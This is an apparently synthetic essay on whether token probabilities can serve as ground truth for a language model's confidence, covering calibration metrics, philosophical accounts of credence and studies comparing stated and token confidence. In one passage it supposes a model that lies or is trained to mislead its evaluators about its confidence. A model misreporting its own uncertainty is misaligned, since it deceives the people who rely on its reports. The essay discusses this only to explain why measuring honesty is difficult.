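# Whether token probability is a valid ground truth for a language model's internal uncertainty

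## Token probabilities, stated confidence and the assumption that joins them

Researchers can estimate a large language model's confidence in an answer in two ways. They can ask the model how sure it is, and it might write "90%". If they have access to the probabilities the model computes to choose its words, they can also look up the probability it gave to the answer. To test whether a model reports its confidence faithfully, researchers often compare the two and treat a mismatch as an error in the report. This test only works if the probability is the model's real confidence. Whether it is depends partly on mathematics, partly on experiments, and partly on what "confidence" can mean for a language model.

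### From logits to the probability of an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, it computes a score called a logit for every token in that vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is a positive number called the temperature, the token probability is

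$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The exponentials make every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to one. The system either samples a token from these probabilities or takes the most probable one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

In an invented example, a model has read "What is the capital of Australia?" and only three next tokens matter: "Can" with logit 2, "Sydney" with logit 1 and "Mel" with logit 0. At temperature $T = 1$, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probability of "Can" falls to 0.51 at $T = 2$ and rises to 0.87 at $T = 0.5$, but the order of the three tokens never changes. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, explain that changing the temperature multiplies every logit by the same positive number, which cannot reorder them. A very high temperature makes all tokens nearly equally likely, and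 a very low one gives almost all the probability to the top token. A token probability therefore depends on the temperature, and the same logits can suggest either low or high confidence.

Most answers take several tokens. The probability of the whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed with the earlier tokens already in place:

$$P(a \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} P(a_t \mid x, a_{<t}).$$

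Here $x$ is everything before the answer, $a_t$ is the answer's $t$-th token and $L$ is the number of tokens. If the model gives "berra" a probability of 0.99 after "Can", the answer "Canberra" has probability 0.67 × 0.99, or about 0.66. This probability depends a good deal on the text in $x$, called the scoring context. The context may be a bare question or a question with instructions, and it may also include some of the model's own reasoning, as in the formula in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025).

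### Asking the model instead

Stated confidence is a confidence level that the model writes out in numbers or words. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) use a common prompt from earlier work that asks for a best guess and the probability that it is correct. A model might reply "Canberra" and "0.9". Other researchers ask for the probability after the model has answered; *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) does so in a separate message.

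A stated confidence is also made of tokens, so it can be confused with the probability of those tokens. A model can write "90" when that token had a probability of only 0.3. The stated confidence is still 90%, and the 0.3 is how likely the model was to choose that number. *ConfTuner* (2025) uses these token probabilities by reading the model's whole distribution over the numbers 0 to 100 at the point where it is about to write one.

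P(True) sits between the two methods. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, first had a model answer a question. They then showed it the question again with that answer as a proposal, offered the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and read the probability of each option. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation* rescales the pair so that they sum to one:

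$$\frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{True}) + P(\text{False})}.$$

If a model assigns 0.60 to "True" and 0.20 to "False", P(True) is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. P(True) is a token probability by construction, but the token is an assessment of the answer rather than part of it. P(True) therefore need not equal the answer probability. A model could assign 0.66 to "Canberra" as an answer, then assign 0.95 to "True" when "Canberra" is presented as a proposed answer.

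All of these numbers can be scored against the facts. A set of confidences is calibrated if it agrees with how often the answers are right: Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of 100 predictions at 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the departure from this ideal into one figure. It sorts $n$ answers into bins $B_m$ of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

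$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

If 60 answers given at 0.9 confidence are right 75% of the time and 40 answers given at 0.6 confidence are right half the time, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of the confidence scores. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose the correct answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and the wrong ones 0.7 and 0.3. The correct answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.83. Halving every confidence would leave AUROC unchanged but change ECE a great deal, so a signal can do well on one measure and badly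 on the other.

### The assumption

The central assumption is that *a model's confidence report is faithful if, and to the extent that, it matches the token probability the model gave to its answer*. Unlike ECE and AUROC, this standard does not require an answer key. By this standard, a model that writes "90%" next to an answer with probability 0.66 has misreported its own state by 24 points, whether or not the answer is right.

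Token probabilities are an attractive standard for checking a model's stated confidence, for three reasons. The model uses them to pick its words, so they are at least part of how it produced the answer, which can't be assumed of a confidence figure it writes on request. They can be used to test stated confidence even on questions whose answers nobody knows. The standard also separates honesty from competence, because a model could be badly wrong about the world and still report its own uncertainty correctly.

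Research on what models know about grammar has used a similar idea. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) treated a model's probabilities over strings as the direct measurement of its linguistic knowledge, and its answers to questions about language as indirect access to the same information. The answers were worse than the probabilities. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, 2025) used this comparison to test introspection in 21 open models. It found no evidence that a model's prompted answers predict its own string probabilities better than they predict those of a nearly identical model.

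But *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) raises the possibility that the two methods draw on different knowledge, one kind for generating text and another, more like knowing a recipe, for judging it. If so, a mismatch between their results need not mean that a report has failed. The assumption is probably most plausible for grammar and word prediction, where the questions are about strings. A question about Australia's capital is about a fact, so it takes a further step to get from the probability of the string "Canberra" to confidence that Canberra is the capital.

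### Token probability as "internal confidence"

Kumar, Morabito and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Under the Hood*, define a model's internal confidence by its token probabilities. They compare the model's "verbalized certainty" with what they call its "actual internal confidence, quantified by token probabilities", and call the correlation between the two Confidence-Probability Alignment.

Their procedure uses multiple-choice questions. The model sees a question, a list of lettered options and the word "Answer:", and replies with a letter. The researchers convert the model's output into token probabilities. Because one option can have several tokens ("B" and "b"), they keep only the most probable form of each, and then divide the chosen option's probability by the sum over all the options. Suppose "B" has 0.60 and "b" 0.05, while the best forms of A, C, D and E have 0.20, 0.05, 0.03 and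 0.02. The sum of the best forms is 0.90, so internal confidence in B is 0.60 / 0.90, or 0.67. (The algorithm as printed actually uses the largest option probability, which is the same thing only as long as the model picks its most probable letter.)

Kadavath and colleagues argued that a model needs to see the answer options before anyone can expect calibrated probabilities from it, because otherwise "Washington" competes with "George Washington, the first US president" and other ways of giving the same answer. The multiple-choice format avoids this problem by showing the options and representing each with one token. However, the resulting number expresses only a preference among those options, and most questions people ask a model do not come with any.

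To measure stated confidence, Kumar and colleagues show the model the question, the options and its answer, attribute the answer to "a language model", and ask how certain it is of that answer. The model chooses from six replies, ranging from "very certain" (scored 1.0) to "very uncertain" (scored 0). The third-person wording is meant to reduce any bias a model has towards its own work. They then compute Spearman's rank correlation between these scores and the token probabilities, which measures whether two lists of numbers rise and fall in the same order. The best model, GPT-4, averaged 0.42. They say the certainty question elicits an estimate of whether the answer is correct, so they are comparing two different things, a judgment about correctness and a probability of choosing a letter, and their definition assumes that the two should agree.

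Kumar and colleagues' classifications can be odd. When asked where one would be concerned about finding a cavity, GPT-4 answered "teeth" with an internal confidence of 0.69 and a stated confidence of very certain. They classify this as "external overconfidence". But most people would also be very certain about teeth, so it is at least as natural to say that 0.69 was too low. They use "internal overconfidence" for the opposite case, where the token probability is higher than the stated confidence. Neither these labels nor a correlation between the two measures can show which one was wrong.

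### Training a model to report its token probability

*Direct Confidence Alignment* (Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to state a confidence that matches its token probability, "taking internal confidence as ground truth". Internal confidence here is the softmax probability of the answer letter. The model answers a multiple-choice question and states a percentage, and the researchers make a copy of the reply in which the token probability replaces the stated number. They then apply Direct Preference Optimization, which trains the model on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. The edited copy is the preferred reply and the original is the rejected one. Whether the answer is correct does not affect which reply is preferred, and some of the 9,348 training examples contain wrong answers.

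They tried the method on three small open models and tested each on four question sets. The averages are mixed:

| Model | Rank correlation, before and after | Average gap between stated and token confidence, in points, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.34, 0.42 | 9.9, 5.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.19, 0.13 | 23.0, 48.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.28, 0.23 | 38.7, 44.0 |

Only Gemma improved on both measures. After training, Mistral stated confidence between 40% and 50% for most questions, while its token probabilities had moved further towards the top of the scale. The training was supposed to move stated confidence towards the token probabilities, which were meant to serve as a fixed reference. Accuracy also changed. Mistral's fell from 33% to 21% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, and Llama's rose on all four question sets.

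These failures don't refute the assumption, since a poor training recipe would produce them whatever the right target is. The success with Gemma is more informative. Its stated and token confidences were both mostly between 90% and 100% before training, and Zhang and colleagues concede that part of the improvement may be a collapse towards high values. On TruthfulQA, the trained Gemma reduced the average gap between the two to about 5 points while answering only 61% of the questions correctly. That is a good result if the goal is to match token probability, but not for a user who relies on a stated confidence of 95%.

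Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method will be most useful where a model's token probabilities are better calibrated than its stated confidence, and that it may otherwise need to be combined with calibration against correct answers. They defend token probability as the target on grounds of transparency, because it makes stated confidence consistent with a signal inside the model. That aim is coherent, but it depends on the signal being the model's uncertainty.

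### Researchers who use the number without the assumption

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, make nearly the same measurement as Kumar and colleagues but claim less for it. They take a softmax over the answer options in 30 models and warn that the result "should not be interpreted as ground-truth uncertainty". They treat it as a proxy, an imperfect indicator of a model's uncertainty, whereas a ground truth would be the standard that stated confidence has to match. They therefore ask three separate questions: whether stated and token confidence rise and fall together, whether they are close in size, and whether either agrees with accuracy. If a model states 95% confidence whenever its token probability is 0.95 and is right 60% of the time, the two confidence measures match perfectly but are far above its accuracy.

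Kim and Kang judge both scores against correctness rather than against each other, and note that a token score need not be a probability of being correct. *ConfTuner* trains stated confidence towards the correctness of the answers. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, also speak of faithfulness, but they steer a model's reported confidence towards an internal estimate of accuracy, which they read from the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes to produce its output). *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses answer probabilities as a baseline for explaining stated confidence.

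Some papers still use the stronger terms, and not always for the same quantity. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) takes the plain average of an answer's token probabilities to reflect "the model's internal certainty", and *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) calls the same average "internal confidence". In the invented "Canberra" example, where the token probabilities are 0.67 and 0.99, the average is 0.83, the product is 0.66, and the geometric mean, which Kim and Kang use to correct for length, is 0.81. A model that stated 82% would look faithful by the average or the geometric mean, since it would be within about a point of each, but overconfident by 16 points by the product.

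### Three claims inside one assumption

The assumption sounds like a single idea, but it contains three claims, and each can fail without the others.

1. Token probability is a stable quantity. For a given model, question and answer there is one number to match, or at least the reasonable ways of reading it nearly agree.
2. Token probability measures confidence in a proposition. The number attached to a string of tokens is, or closely tracks, the model's credence (its degree of belief) that what the string expresses is true.
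3. A report ought to match it. When a model says how confident it is, this is the quantity it should be reporting.

The claim about stability is the easiest to test, because researchers only need to measure the probability again under different conditions. If the probability changes a lot, "the token probability" of an answer is an incomplete description without those conditions, and a verdict on a model's honesty could depend on which prompt or formula a researcher chose. Even a perfectly repeatable probability might reflect how the model prefers to phrase things, in which case a stated confidence that matched it would only reflect that preference. The claim about measurement therefore needs both an argument about what belief would be in a language model and evidence that the probability behaves as a belief should.

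The claim about what a report ought to match isn't empirical in the same way, because it depends on what the report is for. If token probability turned out to be a model's credence, but a badly calibrated one, someone studying introspection would still want the report to match it, since introspection should describe a belief accurately even when the belief is mistaken. Someone deciding whether to act on the answer wants to know how likely it is to be right, so a report that matched the badly calibrated credence would be of little use to them.

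## Whether a probability over tokens can be a degree of belief

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, which can be true or false. Someone can be 80% sure that Canberra is the capital of Australia, for example. The token "Can" is neither true nor false, so nobody can have a credence in it. To get a credence from a token probability, one has to relate the token to a proposition, and also relate how likely the token is to come next to how likely the proposition is to be true.

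A token probability could be a degree of belief in a proposition about the next token. For example, a probability of 0.67 could be a model's credence that the next token is "Can". *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) discusses a related worry from the philosophers Stoljar and Zhang, who suspect that the beliefs a language model reasons from would always be about statistical patterns of tokens and never about the world. But researchers who speak of a model's confidence usually mean its confidence in claims about the world, such as a country's capital or a patient's diagnosis, so they need a way to get from token probabilities to confidence in those claims.

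### The Minimal Assent Connection

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose to put the whole proposition into a question and look at how likely the model is to agree. They call this the Minimal Assent Connection. In its simplest form, the model's credence in a proposition $p$ is

$$cr(p) = P(\text{Yes} \mid \text{Is it the case that } p?).$$

The idea is attractive because a single token can now express an attitude to a complete claim. It works the same way for any proposition and uses only probabilities the model already computes. One would also expect a model that is more confident in $p$ to give "yes" a higher probability, other things equal.

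The simplest form sets the credence too low, because a model can agree in other words. Hofweber and colleagues therefore add up the probabilities of all "assent sequences", such as "yes", "sure" and "I couldn't agree more", to get an assent probability $as(p)$. That is still too low, since some probability goes to replies that avoid the question, such as a statement that an AI model can't address the issue. So they also add up the ways of saying no, which gives a dissent probability $ds(p)$, and ignore everything else:

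$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}.$$

Suppose a model is asked whether Canberra is the capital of Australia and assigns a probability of 0.60 to "yes", 0.12 to other forms of agreement, 0.08 to all forms of denial, and 0.20 to evasive replies. The simplest formula gives a credence of 0.60, and the sum over assent sequences gives 0.72. The final formula gives 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08) = 0.90.

Nobody can list every way of agreeing, so Hofweber and colleagues suggest using only "yes" and "no" in practice, and leave it to experiment to determine how accurate this approximation is for a given model. The approximation has the same form as the rescaled P(True) score. The Minimal Assent Connection does not equate a model's credence with the probability of its answer. If Hofweber and colleagues are right, researchers who compare stated confidence with the probability of the answer's own tokens are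 using the wrong token probability.

They also leave hedged replies, such as "I am quite sure that $p$" and "it is doubtful", out of the credence. They think a model should say it is certain of something only if its credence is very high, and that a mismatch is arguably a form of incoherence. If "I am certain" counted towards the credence, the model's way of expressing confidence would partly determine the credence it was supposed to match. They regard whether current models meet this standard as an open empirical question.

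The definition doesn't require credences to be coherent. A model could have a credence of 0.7 in $p$ and 0.6 in not-$p$, and Hofweber and colleagues would call it irrational without denying that it had credences. They rely on an argument by the philosopher James Joyce, which uses the squared distance of credences from the truth as a measure of inaccuracy (the Brier score, where lower is better). If $p$ is true, credences of 0.7 and 0.6 score 0.3² + 0.6² = 0.45, and if $p$ is false, they score 0.65. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45, which add up to one, score 0.405 and 0.605. Both scores are lower, so a believer who aims at the truth has a reason to be coherent. Betz and Richardson, in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, argued that suitably trained models do have coherent degrees of belief, while Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large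 Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, found that the models they tested did not.

### Which models could have beliefs

The formula produces a number for any language model, including one that believes nothing, as Hofweber and colleagues accept. They point out that a person can learn about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, even though the snow knows nothing. A model might likewise carry information without believing anything.

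They grant for the sake of argument that a model's internal states represent the world, and ask what would make such a state a belief. They answer that a belief is defective if it is false, whereas there's nothing wrong with imagining oneself as the head chef of a French restaurant when one isn't. In a model that has only learned to predict text, they argue, the function of the internal states is to predict text, so a simple but false picture of the world would not be defective if it predicted the text better than a true one. They conclude that the states of such a model are not beliefs, however accurate.

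Further training can change this, because people who rate a model's replies can reward truthfulness, and truth may then become part of the purpose of its internal states. Hofweber and colleagues think training on text selected for being true, or connecting the model to a camera, might do the same. But they point out that human raters reward what they believe is true, which isn't always what is true. On their account, the same probability of "yes" might be a degree of belief in one model and only a prediction about text in another.

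Their proposal has another limit, which is serious for anyone testing honesty. It covers only what they call revealed belief, the belief that shows in a model's replies to questions. They say it won't work for a model that can lie, in the sense of answering contrary to what it believes. A researcher who suspects a model of misreporting its confidence wants a standard that doesn't depend on what the model is disposed to say, but the probability of "yes" is itself such a disposition. It may be more informative than a single written percentage, but a model trained to mislead could mislead in both.

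### Bridge principles and the tokens they count

In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) consider and reject the same formula. Because of the mismatch between tokens and propositions, they ask for a bridge principle, a rule for deriving a model's credence from its token probabilities. They then try three such rules on the question "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?"

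Their simple bridge principle equates a model's credence in a claim with the probability it gives to "Yes". This fails because "sure" and "absolutely" would also affirm the claim, and no affirmative token has a good claim to be preferred over the others. The additive principle adds up the probabilities of all the affirmative tokens. But models also give some probability to irrelevant tokens such as "triangle" and "Basingstoke", so the probabilities of agreeing and disagreeing won't add up to one. The normalised principle, which Hofweber and colleagues use, leaves out the irrelevant tokens and divides the total probability of the affirmative tokens by the total probability of the affirmative and negative tokens.

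Keeling and Street object that the vocabulary contains more than agreement, denial and nonsense. "Triangle" could be ignored because it expresses no attitude to the claim, but "probably", "perhaps", "unlikely" and "unsure" all do. In an extreme case, a model might give "probably" a probability of 0.90, "no" 0.08 and "yes" 0.02. The normalised principle would assign it a credence of 0.02 / 0.10 = 0.20, although it would nearly always reply that the claim is probably true. The reason Hofweber and colleagues give for excluding hedges is a good reason to keep reports separate from credences, but it doesn't make 0.20 a believable result.

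Keeling and Street argue that giving each hedge a value, such as 0.75 for "probably", creates two scales, the probability of the token and the degree of confidence the token expresses. They see no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" and a 12% probability of "probably" into one credence. The result would depend on how much confidence someone decided "probably" stands for. Including hedges this way would also make the model's confidence language part of the standard used to check that language.

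Telling the model to answer only "yes" or "no" would remove most of the hedges. Hofweber and colleagues considered this but preferred not to, because it changes either the text the model is continuing or the model's output. Keeling and Street's other objection applies even to a principle that handled every hedge correctly. "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" are questions about the same proposition, but a model can give "Yes" different probabilities after each, as experiments with reworded questions have found. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.7, a single credence can't equal both. Choosing one wording as official would be arbitrary, and Keeling and Street say it is at best unclear what principle could avoid the choice.

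This last objection is probably the most damaging to the idea that credence simply is a token probability, because any proposition can be reworded. The problem with hedges arises only with questions that elicit them.

### Temperature and sampling

Users can also change the probabilities by adjusting the temperature, without changing the question. Under the normalised principle, the same model could have a credence of 0.88 at a temperature of 1 and 0.73 at a temperature of 2. Keeling and Street argue that a model's credences, if it has any, should be encoded in its weights (the numbers it learned in training), so a quantity that changes with a user's setting seems a poor guide to them.

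They raise this objection mainly against a related method, in which researchers ask a question many times and treat the frequency of an answer as the model's confidence. If a model names Fincher in 95 of 100 trials, its confidence is taken to be about 95%. But this frequency also depends on the sampling method. Top-k sampling draws only from the $k$ most probable tokens, and top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of top tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold. If "yes" has a probability of 0.88 and "no" has 0.12, a top-p threshold of 0.8 leaves "yes" as the only candidate. The model would then answer "yes" in all 100 trials and appear certain only because of the threshold.

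Keeling and Street reply to their own objection by arguing that there is a non-arbitrary choice of both temperature and top-p threshold. A temperature of 1 is typically used in training, when the model learns its probabilities. A top-p threshold of 1 excludes no tokens, so it leaves the learned probabilities unchanged. Results obtained with other settings can therefore count as distorted.

The reply gives a convincing reason to prefer a temperature of 1, since that setting recovers what the model learned about which token comes next. But it does not address the variation between wordings and, as Keeling and Street say, it gives no positive reason to think that the undistorted distribution carries information about credences. A separate argument is needed to show that these learned probabilities are also degrees of belief about film directors.

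### What would count as having a credence

Part of the disagreement is about what credences are. Keeling and Street distinguish two views that philosophers and economists hold about people. On the mentalist view, a credence is a real state of mind that, together with the agent's utilities (how much it wants various outcomes), causes behaviour. On the behaviourist view, credences are part of a mathematical description of the agent's choices. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that an agent whose preferences are consistent enough chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility with one particular set of credences. Behaviourists hold that having those credences is nothing more than choosing in this way.

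To attribute degrees of belief to a model, a behaviourist would want to see a consistent pattern of choices, for example between bets, and would have no special interest in token probabilities or in what the model says about itself. A mentalist would want evidence of an internal state that represents how likely a proposition is and helps to cause what the model does. A finding that probes can predict from a model's activations whether a sentence is true would be relevant, but Keeling and Street consider it inconclusive. It shows that the activations contain information about truth, but a probe could make the same predictions from desires that happened to correlate with truth.

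Keeling and Street think that researchers who attribute confidence to language models usually speak as mentalists. These researchers cite confidence reports and answer frequencies rather than choices, and they say that a model's confidence offers insight into its processing, which a description of its choices couldn't do. Researchers could instead extract useful probabilities from a model without caring whether it believes anything. That would be enough for someone who only wants well-calibrated numbers, but not for someone who wants to know whether a model is honest about itself, which Keeling and Street show is often the stated aim. Testing stated confidence against token probability serves that aim, so it needs the stronger, mentalist claim.

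Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that token probabilities don't meet the mentalist standard. A belief normally affects action by combining with a desire. Someone who believes it is raining takes an umbrella because they want to stay dry, and with a different desire they would act differently. Token probabilities produce output without combining with a desire, since the system just samples from them or takes the largest. Goldstein also argues that the probabilities can't be expected values that already include desires, because the probability that one of two mutually exclusive things happens is the sum of their probabilities, whereas the expected value of that outcome is a weighted average of their values.

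This is a strong argument against treating the final probabilities as beliefs, but it leaves room for beliefs further back. Goldstein accepts that a network could in principle contain credences and utilities that together shape its token probabilities. The token probabilities would then be among the effects of the model's beliefs, in roughly the way that a person's words are. (He doubts that even this would be enough, because he argues that the resulting outputs would still lack the coherence of rational action.)

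People might not pass these tests either. *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (Jessica, 2026) recounts a talk in which the audience objected to the word "beliefs" for language models. The speaker replied that it isn't clear what people's beliefs are either, or whether they are consistent. That is a fair reply, and it counts against concluding from inconsistent answers alone that a model has no beliefs. It doesn't support the claim that a particular number is the model's degree of belief, since nobody claims that a particular answer from a person is that person's belief.

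### The die that lands on four

In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) provide a case where the probability of a reply is plainly the wrong kind of thing to express confidence, although the discussion so far has treated it as roughly the right kind. They gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat ten prompts about chance, such as flipping a coin, rolling a six-sided die or picking a Shakespeare play, and told the models to reply only with the result. Each prompt had a plain version and a version that made the intended distribution explicit, for instance by calling the die "fair" or asking for a play "uniformly at random". They drew five replies from each model for each version and averaged the token probabilities.

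Every reply was a possible outcome of the scenario. The probabilities, however, were nowhere near uniform:

| Prompt | Probability if uniform | GPT-4.1, plain and explicit | DeepSeek-Chat, plain and explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.5 | 1.0, 0.999 | 1.0, 0.998 |
| Die roll | 0.167 | 0.96, 0.924 | 0.3, 0.593 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | 0.33 | 0.52, 0.5 | 0.7, 0.978 |
| Playing card | 0.019 | 0.4, 0.13 | 0.6, 0.994 |
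| Shakespeare play | 0.026 | 0.66, 0.2 | 0.979, 0.4 |

Both models gave a 4 on all ten die rolls and heads on every coin flip. Entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, is 2.58 bits for a fair die. For GPT-4.1 it was 0.279 bits, and 0.447 when the prompt said "fair". The explicit wording usually moved GPT-4.1 in the right direction, but it made DeepSeek-Chat more predictable on four of the ten prompts.

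The DeepSeek figures for the die are a little strange. If the model's probability of answering 4 had averaged 0.3 on the plain prompt, the chance of five fours in a row would have been about 1 in 400. The paper also identifies "DeepSeek-Chat" as R1-0528, a reasoning model, so the 0.3 may not accurately measure its chance of answering 4. GPT-4.1's figures are easier to interpret.

In example conversations, both models could state the correct distributions. GPT-4.1 could therefore explain that each face of a fair die has a probability of one in six, and still put 0.924 on "4" when asked to roll one. The 0.924 shows that the model had almost no uncertainty about what to say, but it doesn't measure how uncertain the outcome of a fair roll is. Reading it as a credence would imply that the model thought the die was loaded.

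A defender of token probability can answer that there was no die and the model wasn't trying to say anything true, so its reply expressed no belief. That seems right, which means the study doesn't refute a claim limited to factual questions. But the probability of giving an answer can also differ from the degree of belief in it when there is a fact to get right. *Assertion is Weak* (Mandelkern and Dorst, 2022) describes a lottery in which 1,500 people have one ticket each and Claire has the other 500. If someone asks who will win, it is natural to reply "I think Claire will win", although the speaker should give her only a one-in-four chance.

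A model that handled the lottery sensibly might give the answer "Claire" a probability of 0.95, because she is clearly the best guess, and then state a confidence of 25%. That confidence would be exactly right, but anyone who assumed it should match the answer's token probability would judge the model underconfident by 70 percentage points.

The Minimal Assent Connection has the same problem. A sensible model asked "Is it the case that Claire will win?" could put 0.95 on "no", which gives it a credence of about 0.05 when it should be 0.25. The formula returns 0.25 only if the model would say "yes" a quarter of the time, so it works only if a model divides its replies in proportion to its confidence. There is some reason to expect this of a model trained to predict text, since the best prediction for "yes" is the frequency with which "yes" follows such questions. But on Hofweber and colleagues'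 account, a model that has only learned to predict text has no beliefs. Training that rewards truthful replies might give the model beliefs, but it might equally teach the model to give the most likely answer every time.

### Evidence of a credence, or the credence itself

Under all three of Keeling and Street's bridge principles, a model has a certain credence if and only if some combination of its token probabilities has that value. Hedges, rewordings and the lottery are good counterexamples to such an equality, but token probabilities can be evidence of a model's credences without equalling them. Suppose a model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 for 70% of the claims it firmly believed and for 20% of the claims it didn't. A probability above 0.8 would then multiply the odds that the model firmly believed the claim by 3.5, even if the probability never equalled its credence. Token probabilities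 can vary with wording and still be informative, just as people's survey answers can.

So token probability could still be evidence of credence despite the objections. Keeling and Street conclude only that it is unclear how to infer credences from output probabilities, and that current techniques might fail to track them. Inferring credences is difficult because nobody can look up which claims a model firmly believes, so the 70% and the 20% in the example aren't available for any real model.

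*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) offers a way forward without that information. It treats a belief as a hidden quantity and each prompt as one measurement of it. The researchers give a model many different prompts about the same cases and test whether a single number per case is enough to reconstruct the replies reasonably well. If the model's behaviour were incoherent, no such number would exist. They find that one does exist for highly capable models in the decision problems they studied, and conclude that "belief" is a useful abstraction for predicting what these models do.

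This approach also makes it possible to assess how good each measurement is, and stated probabilities did relatively well, especially in highly capable models. This is evidence against assuming that a model's written report must be less reliable than its token probabilities. The result fits better with the conditions for belief that *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) attributes to the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They don't think a single verbal report is enough to meet these conditions, and a single token probability wouldn't be enough either.

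If token probability is evidence of a model's credence rather than the credence itself, a model that writes "90%" next to an answer with a probability of 0.66 hasn't necessarily misreported its confidence. The 24-point gap could come from an error in the report, an error in token probability as a measure of credence, or both. To separate the two, a researcher would need to know how much the 0.66 reflects the model's confidence in the claim and how much it reflects probability being split among different phrasings of the answer.

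## How one answer's probability is divided among wordings, tokenizations and lengths

Suppose someone asks a language model for the most populous country in North America, and the model gives five complete answers these (invented) probabilities:

| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| the United States | 0.28 |
| USA | 0.22 |
| America | 0.12 |
| the U.S. | 0.06 |
| Canada | 0.32 |

The model puts 0.68 of its probability on the United States, but that probability is divided among different names for the country, so a system that picks the most probable string would answer "Canada". The string "the United States" has a probability of only 0.28. If the model writes that string and states a confidence of 68%, comparing the two numbers makes it look overconfident by 40 points, even though 68% matches the total probability it gives the country.

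The 0.68 is a meaning-level probability. If $m$ is the set of all strings that express the same answer, then

$$P(m \mid x) = \sum_{a \in m} P(a \mid x).$$

Canada has few other names, so the string "Canada" gets nearly all of its answer's probability, while "the United States" gets less than half of its answer's. The two strings' probabilities therefore aren't comparable as measures of confidence, even though they come from the same model and question.

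### Competition between wordings

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named the problem in *Surface Form Competition*. A surface form is a string that expresses an idea, and strings that express the same idea compete for a fixed amount of probability. One of their multiple-choice questions asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option, but a model is more likely to write "bathtub", which isn't on the list. They also found that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but gave "Canada" the higher probability once they replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A."

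Their correction compares an answer's probability after the question with its probability after a short generic text, such as "the answer is:". If $x$ is the question and $x_{\text{domain}}$ the generic text, the score of an answer $y$ is

$$\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}.$$

The logarithm of this ratio is called domain conditional pointwise mutual information. Suppose the question raises the probability of "U.S. of A." from 0.00001 to 0.002 and that of "Canada" from 0.01 to 0.32. The ratios are 200 and 32, so "U.S. of A." scores higher despite its tiny probability.

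Holtzman and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of eight sizes and 16 test sets. Depending on the size, the corrected score had the best accuracy, or tied for it, on 62.5% to 87% of the test sets. The largest GPT-3 shows how much the choice of score can matter. These are its accuracies, in percent, on four sets of multiple-choice questions:

| Test set | Answer probability | Length-normalized | Corrected |
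|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| HellaSwag (plausible endings) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |

They also tested directly whether competition between wordings was the problem, since better accuracy alone doesn't establish that. One of the test sets, COPA, has items such as "The bar closed because", followed by either "it was crowded" or "it was 3 AM". They reversed each item, so that the model scored "the bar closed" after "It was crowded so" and after "It was 3 AM so". The scored string was then the same in both cases and had no rival wordings. In the original order, changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the answer's log probability from about −16 to −20, a factor of about 55 in probability if the logarithms are natural. In the reversed order, the same change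 made almost no difference.

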